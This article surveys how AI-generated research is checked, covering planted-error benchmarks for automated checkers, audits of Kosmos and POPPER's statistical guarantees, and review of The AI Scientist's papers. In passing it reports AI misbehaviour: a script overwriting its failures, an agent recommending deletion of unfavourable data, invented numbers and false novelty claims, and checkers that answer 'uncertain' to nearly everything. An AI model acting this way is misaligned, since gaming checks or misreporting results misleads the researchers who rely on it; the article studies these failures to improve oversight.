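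The percentage of claims reproduced depends on how an agent counts claims. An agent that splits one easy result into five claims will report a higher percentage than one that counts it once. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent made twelve attempts to replicate four papers and matched all 158 targets it had recorded. But repeated attempts on the same paper divided the paper into different targets, and some came closer to the published numbers than others.

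Reading the code takes fewer resources than running every experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, then used a second pass to try to refute its findings. The agent could retrieve code for only 87 papers, and for just eight of those it found code for every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven researchers evaluated 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This is good evidence of precision, but it doesn't measure how many errors the agent missed.

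### Rigour and novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is narrow. Two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 lower for novelty.

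Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human papers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two judges read only text, so they could reward a careful description of an experiment but could not have detected a script that overwrote its failures.

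The evidence on novelty is stronger. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones) with 166 papers on the subject accepted by major conferences. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies, and a solution that beat the strongest baseline in 76% and 11% respectively. The comparison favours the human papers because conferences select for novelty and the agents' studies had not been through that selection, but this is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

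In most of their studies, the agents instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves. Re-running such a study can confirm that the problem occurs there, but someone has to test other models and tasks to find out whether it occurs elsewhere.

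## CRED: measuring automated checkers with planted errors

When an automated checker reports an error, a person can read the paper and decide whether the report is right. Errors the checker missed are harder to find, because someone has to know they are there. Iversen and colleagues could therefore measure how often their code auditor's reports were wrong, but not how many errors it missed. One way to measure this is to plant errors in papers and count how many the checker finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, two economists at the University of Zurich, tested 80 configurations of AI models on papers with known errors. By July 2026, the best configuration found 99% of them.

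### A thousand unchecked papers

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project generated 1,000 economics papers with AI from January to April 2026. Each paper estimates the effect of a real policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a law. According to the catalogue entry *Project APE*, the system writes whole papers from public data and enters them in a tournament against peer-reviewed articles from two leading economics journals. A small Gemini model picks the better paper in each pair. The ranking depends only on these picks, so a well-written paper with a wrong estimate can still win.

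Paying experts to review all 1,000 papers would have cost too much. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott use an imaginary paper to illustrate what an automated reviewer would have to do. The paper reports using US Census Bureau data and a two-way fixed effects regression, a method that removes both stable differences between places and changes that affect every place at once. It reports that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that an effect at least this large would occur by chance 2% of the time if the policy did nothing. Each of these statements is either true or false, and a good checker should detect the false ones.

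If an AI checks the outputs, somebody still has to check the AI. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare this to a problem the economist David Rahman studied in 2012, in which an employer hires a monitor to watch the workers but can't tell whether the monitor is doing the job. A tester can check the AI by planting errors, because the tester then knows what it should report.

### How the test works

The test starts from a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists kinds of error that a policy-evaluation paper can contain. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise it the way medical researchers revise their classification of diseases, so each result applies to a particular version of the codebook. The current version is 0.92.

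A planted error could be a single changed number. Suppose the main table of the imaginary paper gives the effect as 15 points with a standard error of 6.4. The effect is then about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which fits the p-value of 0.02. A tester changes the standard error to 9.4 and leaves everything else alone. The effect is now 1.6 standard errors from zero and the p-value should be about 0.11, so the table contradicts the paper's claim of a statistically significant effect. To count as finding the error, a checker must point out this contradiction, not just warn that the estimates may be imprecise. For this reason, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate an error as well as identify it.

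The share of planted errors that a checker finds is its recall. To measure its precision, someone must also judge its alarms, because the original paper may contain mistakes that nobody planted. An alarm about one of those would be correct even though the mistake isn't on the tester's list.

The benchmark SPOT contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction (*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*). SPOT counts every finding that does not match one of these errors as a false alarm. But *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes a documented case in which an unlisted finding was a real error, so SPOT's precision does not measure the share of findings that are true. For CRED, the expert Bente Presse judged findings in a separate evaluation of precision.

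### From 30% to 99%

About 18 months before the September results, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. These figures are for papers with one known error each.

The difference between five in six and 99% matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the papers that pass. Suppose 600 of 1,000 papers contain one serious error each, and the checker raises no false alarms.

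| Recall | Flawed papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 420 of 600 | 51% |
| 83% (five in six) | 100 of 600 | 20% |
| 99% | 6 of 600 | 1.5% |

Checking has also become much cheaper. The lowest price for 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, or by half about every two months. The lowest price for 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott got especially good value from ensembles, which pool the findings of several models, when they used mostly open-weight models.

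They also tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors, and recall fell. This is a serious limitation for AI-written papers, which may contain many errors. A person could correct the first error and run the checker again, but that takes more work than a single scan. The two-error tests do not yet include every new model, and the 99% figure for Codex 5.6 Sol applies only to papers with one error.

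Another test measured repeatability in ten configurations. Two checkers with the same average recall can differ in how much a second run helps. If a checker always finds the same 80% of errors, running it twice still finds 80%. If it has an 80% chance of finding each error independently on each run, two runs together find 96% on average (1 − 0.2²). Users can therefore use repeated runs to decide whether to run the same checker again or switch to a different one.

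### From planted errors to natural ones

Users want the checker to find errors that nobody planted, and these may be harder to detect. Changing one number in a finished paper often creates a contradiction with another table or the text. But a human or AI author who misunderstands the data may make the same mistake throughout the paper, leaving no contradiction to find.

Omissions may leave even less evidence. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the other seven were cases where Litvak had deleted information. Missing information is common in AI-written research. Many papers in *Into the Unknown*, for example, left out required work. A checker that reads only the paper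 may have no way to know that an experiment is missing.

Litvak published these results in November, four months after Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED. The papers in the two benchmarks came from different fields, and Litvak's contained an average of ten errors each. That probably made the task harder, since recall on CRED fell when papers contained only two errors. The gap between 71% and 99% therefore does not prove that either benchmark is misleading, but a user cannot assume that 99% recall on one set of planted errors carries over to another set, let alone to natural errors. At 71% recall, 174 of the 600 flawed papers in the example above would pass, and they would make up 30% of all the papers that passed.

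Results in 2025 were also lower on natural errors than on planted ones. No model tested on SPOT found more than about 21% of its errors, while models of a similar age found around 30% of those in CRED. The benchmarks again differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to planting. SPOT's figure is also too old to describe current models.

A checker's measured recall also depends on the mix of planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that one commercial tool, Reviewer3, found 35.4% of planted errors in experiments but only 10.0% of those in reasoning. The same tool would score about 23% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, and 35% on one with only experimental errors. OpenAIReview, which keeps a running summary as it reads, had recall 10 to 18 percentage points higher than a model given a single prompt for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments.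 For small changes to mathematical symbols, the difference was slight (47.3% against 45.8%). Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so these figures can't be used to calculate a checker's recall on them.

CRED also covers only the kinds of error that its makers thought of. They call these first-order concerns and do not claim that the list is complete. An AI system that writes thousands of papers could develop a new kind of mistake, and CRED scores would not show that the checkers were missing it. Checkers may also be weak on unusual research designs. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) uses the APE papers to study whether research agents do better when they follow approaches already common in the literature. If they do, checkers could also do worse on uncommon approaches, because they are built on the same kind of model.

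A better test would use natural errors that experts have found in a random sample of AI-written papers. Experts miss errors too, but probably different ones from those that automated checkers miss. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs.

### False alarms

Recall is easy to raise if false alarms are not penalized. A checker that reported every error in the codebook for every paper would find all the planted ones but would be useless. The text-only referees in the agent-run journal had a milder version of this fault, because they raised the same objections to corrected drafts as to flawed ones.

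Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with Codex 5.5 on its high setting, which had the best recall when they chose it, rather than with Codex 5.6 Sol. Codex 5.6 Sol may be just as precise, or it may find more errors partly by raising more alarms. Combining one model's recall with the other's precision would therefore not describe any single checker. The pooled figure of 93 has a similar weakness, because combining the output of many systems also combines their mistakes, and Litvak did not measure false alarms.

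Precision also depends on how many errors the papers contain. Suppose a checker finds every error and raises one false alarm for every two papers. If each paper has five errors, two papers produce ten correct alarms and one false one, for a precision of 91%. If two papers have only one error between them, precision falls to 50%, even though the checker behaves the same way.

A checker can reduce the time people lose to false alarms by supplying evidence they can inspect quickly. Every finding from Iversen and colleagues' auditor cites specific places in the paper and the code, and about half include a test that the agent wrote and a reader can run. The auditor's severity ratings also help a reader decide where to start, and it rated almost two-thirds of its findings as medium or high.

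### Scanning the 1,000 papers

By 6 September 2026, automated checkers had scanned all 1,000 APE papers, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott were analysing the results. Multiplying the number of alarms from such a scan by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of the number of errors. If the scan raised 2,000 alarms with 80% precision, 1,600 would be real errors. The papers would then contain about 1,620 errors if recall were 99%, or about 2,250 if it were 71%. Uncertainty about the share of natural errors that the checkers catch therefore affects the estimate, even when experts have judged the alarms carefully.

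The scan would also need a comparison with papers written by people. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports an automated check of 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that accompany articles, from five economics journals. The check flagged discrepancies between the recalculated and published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices, which is 78% if each package belongs to one article. A similar figure for the APE papers would not show that AI-written papers are less reliable than published ones. Some of the flags may be false, and a discrepancy need not change an article's conclusion.

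### Checkers that answer "uncertain"

A checker can also avoid mistakes by refusing to decide. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, tested pipelines in which several AI agents examine a scientific claim before the system accepts it. The benchmark covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea is new. Its main measure is the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of accepted claims that are false:

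FDR = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

The pipelines were supposed to lower this rate, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o they mostly led the models to answer "uncertain", and the systems did not accept many true claims. In many conditions, they accepted nothing, which made the rate undefined (0/0).

A low rate can hide the same problem. Suppose four checkers each examine 100 claims, of which 40 are true.

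| Checker | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | FDR | Share of true claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts two claims and answers "uncertain" to the rest | 2 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Always answers "uncertain" | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Accepts 40 claims | 36 | 4 | 10% | 90% |
| Accepts everything | 40 | 60 | 60% | 100% |

The checker with an FDR of 0% leaves 98 of the 100 claims undecided. The one with an FDR of 10% makes four mistakes but finds almost all the true claims, so most researchers would prefer it despite its higher FDR. Coverage, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues report for their number-tracing program, is the share of all claims that a checker certifies. Reporting it shows the difference between these two checkers, since it is 2% for the first and 40% for the second.

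GPT-5.4 had the opposite fault. It accepted nearly every claim and had an FDR of 0.75. A checker that accepts everything has an FDR equal to the share of false claims in the test, so this figure may reflect the mix of claims more than GPT-5.4's ability to judge them. Because the pipeline pushed different models in opposite directions, a team should test its pipeline again whenever it changes the model. Some of the models in the benchmark are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

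Repeated self-refinement, in which a model revises its own work, raised the FDR for every model tested. One possible reason is that a revision can make a false claim more convincing without making it true.

An answer of "uncertain" is still useful if a person then examines the claim. A checker that reliably settles 70 of 100 papers and passes on the other 30 saves an expert most of the work. But it has to pass on the right 30, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the confidence scores of current checkers are too poorly calibrated for this. If a checker is right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, an editor who skips human review for those papers will accept a wrong verdict on one in five of them instead of one in a hundred.

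## Kosmos: testing data-driven hypotheses statistically

A paper can contain none of the errors an automated checker looks for and still report a pattern that arose by chance. This risk is high when a system searches one dataset for anything interesting, as Kosmos does. Edison Scientific, a spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025.

### How a run works

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 GB. Each run is a series of cycles (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which its makers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks.

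For example, Kosmos received data on gene activity in mice of different ages and looked for why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region Alzheimer's disease affects early, are vulnerable to ageing. It found that a gene called Atp10a became less active in these neurons with age. It then tested whether related genes compensated for the loss, and found that nine also became less active. From this it proposed that the ageing neurons expose a molecule on their surface that prompts immune cells to remove them.

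A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers per run. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or the notebook that contains the analysis, so a reader can trace it to its source.

### The developers' audit

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages fit only one set of counts:

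| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the gap between interpretation and data analysis is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Mitchener and colleagues think the main cause is that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable.

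In one genetic study, Kosmos's analysis was sound but its interpretation was doubtful. Kosmos and a human team used the same data to look for proteins that might cause scarring of the heart. Each found 32 candidates, 31 of which were the same, and both ranked the protein SOD2 first. Kosmos then suggested that a DNA variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA binds, but current databases predict no such site at that position.

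Errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several statements. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needed four correct analyses and one correct interpretation would hold only 31% of the time (0.855⁴ × 0.579).

More basically, the audit can't show whether a pattern would appear in another dataset, because an expert who reproduces an analysis confirms only that the pattern is present in the original one. Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in an announcement also titled *Kosmos*, warn that the system often pursues statistically significant but irrelevant findings, and that it is more likely to chase spurious correlations in longer runs. Edison has since replaced this version, which White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. The successor they describe writes its own tools and talks with scientists as it works, so the 2025 accuracy figures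 may not apply to it.

### Comparison with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three hypotheses Kosmos had produced about radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis from public data, then repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes. The random selections served as a null model. If many of them do as well as the genes Kosmos chose, its choice has no special support.

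| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five DNA damage response genes predict the response of genes controlled by the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 sets |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | r = 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 | r = 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes |
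| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613, hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.7% of 5,000 sets on concordance, 37.4% on hazard ratio |

OGT and CDO1 were parts of a single hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the p53 hypothesis false, the CDO1 part well supported, and the prostate score plausible but uncertain.

Calling the p53 hypothesis false is too strong, because it was tested on only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of those rankings (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, which is almost exactly what the random gene sets produced. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8.3%), so this dataset could never have supported the hypothesis at the usual 5% level. The data did not justify presenting the link as a discovery, as Kosmos did, but they are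 also too limited to refute it.

The strength of the evidence for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos found it. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes had a correlation at least as strong. If the literature on metabolism and stress led Kosmos to CDO1 before it looked at the correlation, a result in the top 0.39% is impressive. If Kosmos scanned every gene and picked one with a high correlation, it was bound to find one about this strong. Nusrat and Nusrat's test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos, but data from new cell lines could.

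The two measures for the prostate score disagree. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first, so guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio is the factor by which the risk of relapse multiplies for each extra unit of score, so it depends on the score's scale. If one gene set's scores vary half as much between patients as another's, the logarithm of its hazard ratio will be about twice as large for the same ranking. Nusrat and Nusrat used average gene activity as the score, which varies more for some sets than for others. Concordance is the fairer comparison because scale doesn't affect it, and the Kosmos score's concordance beat that of 98% of random sets.

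### Real but unremarkable correlations

The prostate score's hazard ratio had a p-value of 0.007 in an ordinary test, which checks whether the score is related to relapse at all. Comparing the score with the random gene sets tests whether it is more closely related to relapse than other genes are.

In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested sets of genes on data from 295 patients. A set linked to laughter after meals and one linked to social defeat in mice both predicted survival. They also generated random sets matching the sizes of those in a large public collection, and 77% of these were associated with survival at p < 0.05. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90% were.

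These correlations are real. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the genes measured rise or fall with the rate of cell division, so almost any large set of genes carries some information about that rate. Venet and colleagues compare this to the fact that people live longer in countries with more televisions per household. Both depend on wealth, so the correlation doesn't show that televisions improve health.

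Venet and colleagues also tested 47 published breast cancer signatures, many of which researchers had offered as evidence that some biological mechanism drives the disease. About 60% predicted survival no better than the best 5% of random gene sets of the same size. After they adjusted the data for cell division, most of the association with survival disappeared.

Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the prostate score also tracks cell division, but they did not adjust for it. In their data, most random sets had a concordance near 0.5, so the background signal appears much weaker than in breast cancer.

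### Combining several tests

A single correlation is rarely enough to support a broad hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein". *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests such a hypothesis several times and combines the evidence. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

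In POPPER, one agent derives a measurable implication of the hypothesis and designs a test of it. A language model then checks whether the test is relevant to the hypothesis. If it is, another agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value. POPPER combines the result with those of earlier tests, then either stops or designs another test.

Ordinary p-values make this kind of stopping risky, because a system that keeps testing until something is significant will eventually succeed by chance. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim of no effect. If that claim is true, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20 whatever rule the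 gambler uses for when to stop, since a higher chance would push the average above $1.

*E-values* (2019) calls a function that makes this conversion a calibrator. POPPER uses the family

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

Setting κ to 0.5 gives e = 0.5/√p. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e is

∫₀¹ 0.5/√p dp = 1

POPPER combines valid sequential e-values by multiplying them. For a false-positive rate of α, it accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

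| p-value | e-value | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.09 | 1.67 | 20.8 |

The last test is not significant by itself, but it raises the total above 20. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and lowers the total.

This flexibility makes it harder to reach 20. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to do so alone. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, requires the tests to be independent and their number to be fixed in advance. It gives about 0.002 for the three p-values in the table, which looks like much stronger evidence than 20.8.

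### When the guarantee holds

The 5% limit is a mathematical theorem, but it depends on conditions that a language model can break.

Every test must look for an effect that would be absent if the hypothesis were false. In one illustration, POPPER examined whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, by testing whether GRAP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. The relevance checker scored this test 0.8 and accepted it. But a gene can be more active in immune tissues without regulating interleukin-2, so a tiny p-value could support a false hypothesis.

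Each p-value must also be valid given the earlier results. Suppose an agent repeats the same analysis on the same data ten times and gets p = 0.1 each time. Each p-value converts to an e-value of 1.58, and multiplying the ten e-values gives about 98, although the repeats add no evidence to the first weak result. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that e-values can be averaged however strongly they depend on each other. Averaging these ten gives 1.58.

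Finally, the agent must choose each test without access to the data that test will use. POPPER gives its design agent the earlier p-values, but only the names and descriptions of the remaining tables and columns. This protection can fail if the language model was trained on the dataset, because its choice of tests may then reflect which comparisons are significant. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend datasets that are unlikely to have been in the training data. Kosmos does not choose its tests independently of the data, because it uses the results of earlier analyses to plan new ones on the same dataset. Multiplying e-values from its analyses would therefore provide no statistical guarantee.

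Failed analyses also need careful handling. In a test of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, POPPER got p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, plus one attempt that produced no result. The e-values for the three p-values multiply to about 61, but the published total is 30.78, which fits only if the failed attempt also counted as 0.5. Counting it this way is cautious, because ignoring failures can inflate the error rate if analyses fail more often when the evidence is weak.

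### POPPER's error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a benchmark drawn from published research in six fields, and on hypotheses about genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data, which breaks any link between them. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10%. In the table, the number before each slash is the share of false hypotheses accepted, and the number after it is the share of true ones.

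| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| ReAct, a general coding agent | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

POPPER stayed close to the 10% limit and still accepted more than half of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 task, though the comparison was small. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast as they were.

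These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Both models used the same formula, so the difference came from how they designed, ran and interpreted the tests. Among 128 failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%). In another 17.2%, the test did not follow from the hypothesis.

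Shuffling the data may also make the task too easy, because it removes the real but irrelevant links that genes have, such as GRAP2's possible link with immune tissue. In practice, many false hypotheses concern genes with such links, so POPPER could accept more of them than the table suggests. Running it on randomly chosen genes in the original data would help measure this, as the radiation audit did for Kosmos.

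### Thousands of hypotheses on one dataset

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately so, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, many accepted hypotheses may still be false if few of the tested ones are true. E-values alone do not solve this. They allow repeated looks at one hypothesis as data accumulate, but *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* explains that they do not correct for looking in many different places.

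A Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses on average. If each made only one test at the 5% level and no effects existed, about eight would still give significant results by chance. Rodriques and Hinks often run Kosmos several times on the same objective, which adds chances for false positives.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Kosmos used it in the SOD2 study, where the threshold of 0.0000352 corresponds to about 1,420 tests. Kosmos was less strict in a study of type 2 diabetes, where it checked several databases to see whether five genes near a DNA variant were targets of any of 12 regulatory proteins. It found one match with a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.042) and used it in its proposed mechanism. If that p-value is uncorrected, it is weak evidence, because 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below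 0.05 by chance 46% of the time.

Bonferroni can discard many true hypotheses when the number of tests is large. Researchers can instead limit the false discovery rate. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops methods for doing this when hypotheses arrive one after another, as they do from an LLM agent, and nobody knows the final number in advance.

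Any correction has to count every analysis the system tried, including those it left out of the report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to try many reasonable analyses and report only the one that supports a preferred claim. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for product experiments that sometimes recommended removing data from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for this and separates exploratory analysis from confirmatory tests.

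Telling an agent to be strict helps only partly. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested four agents on financial data with known answers. When nothing could predict returns, all four reported a finding more often than a conventional statistical test did. Adding a sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced false positives for three of them, but they also detected fewer real effects.

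Testing hypotheses on new data is a stronger check than repeating the analysis on the same data. Suppose a system tests 10,000 false hypotheses at the 5% level. About 500 will pass, and all 500 will pass again if someone repeats the analysis on the same data. On new data, only about 25 of them would pass. With a Bonferroni correction for the 500 candidates, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. Researchers without a second dataset can hold out part of the first.

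Mitchener and colleagues tested the hypothesis about ageing neurons on mouse data from another research group. The same genes declined with age, although the changes were smaller, possibly because the other group had measured whole cells instead of cell nuclei. A human dataset showed a similar trend. These results are better evidence than any re-analysis of the original mouse data, but they confirm only the pattern in gene activity, not the claim that immune cells remove the neurons as a result.

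New data also cannot rule out a shared cause. When Venet and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second group of breast cancer patients, the published signatures ranked almost exactly as before, because cell division affects survival in both groups. A strong correlation between CDO1 and the radiation response in new cell lines would make chance unlikely, but the two could still have a shared cause. To find out whether CDO1 affects the response, someone would have to change its activity in cells and irradiate them.

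## The AI Scientist: review by human experts

A pattern can hold up on new data and still be unimportant. Judging whether it matters takes people who know the field. Journals and conferences do this through peer review, in which experts read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. In 2025 the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, wrote a paper that scored high enough to pass peer review at a workshop.

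### How the system writes a paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) describes the version that was tested. The system receives a broad topic, proposes ideas and searches a database of papers for earlier work on them. It then writes code for an experiment and improves it by tree search, where each branch is a different version of the code. At each step, the system repairs some versions that crashed and refines some that ran.

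The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and changing one component at a time to see which ones matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the version to carry forward, and the system repeats the best experiments with different random seeds. The system then writes the manuscript, and a model that can read images checks the figures. Because the evaluator inside the loop is an AI model, it was useful to have outside reviewers judge the results.

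### Three manuscripts at a workshop

ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference whose workshops accept preliminary work. One of its 2025 workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative and unexpected results. With the organisers' permission, Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-generated manuscripts to this workshop, to be reviewed with 40 others. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

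One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled how to treat fully AI-generated work.

Nobody edited the code, results or text, but people chose which manuscripts the reviewers saw. The researchers picked three of about 40 ideas the system generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. They wanted to find out whether the system could write at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

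*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later article in Nature, gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, against 32% for the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). So the test showed that the system could write a paper reviewers found good enough for a workshop, which was new in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the system's usual output.

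Yamada and colleagues also judged the three papers and thought that one, the one the reviewers liked, was good enough for the workshop and that none was good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures as underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

### Faults outside the manuscript

The successful paper was about helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, in this case arithmetic expressions. During training, the system added a penalty for large changes in the network's representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help, and the reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result.

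When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. If this means that 57% of the test expressions had also appeared in training, the test measured memory at least as much as generalisation. The overlap could also have hidden a real benefit. If the penalty raised accuracy on new expressions by 10 percentage points and made no difference to familiar ones, the measured gain would be only 4.3 points. The negative conclusion may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

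The code also applied the penalty to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it. The manuscript was unclear about this, and a reader could easily think the penalty applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory. The reviewer who gave the 7 described it that way, and so assessed a different method from the one that had run, but reported being confident in the assessment. The other published review gave a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which on the form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

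Some faults were visible in the paper itself. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text. Neither published review mentions these faults.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had already found many more faults in the first version of the system by running it themselves. That version needs a person to supply working code and some starting ideas. They asked it for ways to make recommender systems use less energy and gave it two ideas, neither entirely new. The system added ten of its own and labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Beel and colleagues think the system missed the earlier work because it judged novelty by searching for keywords.

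Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment concerned e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data. The plan was to try values of e from 2 to 5, but the code kept e at 2 and never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The results showed e-fold outperforming the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold can only save computation.

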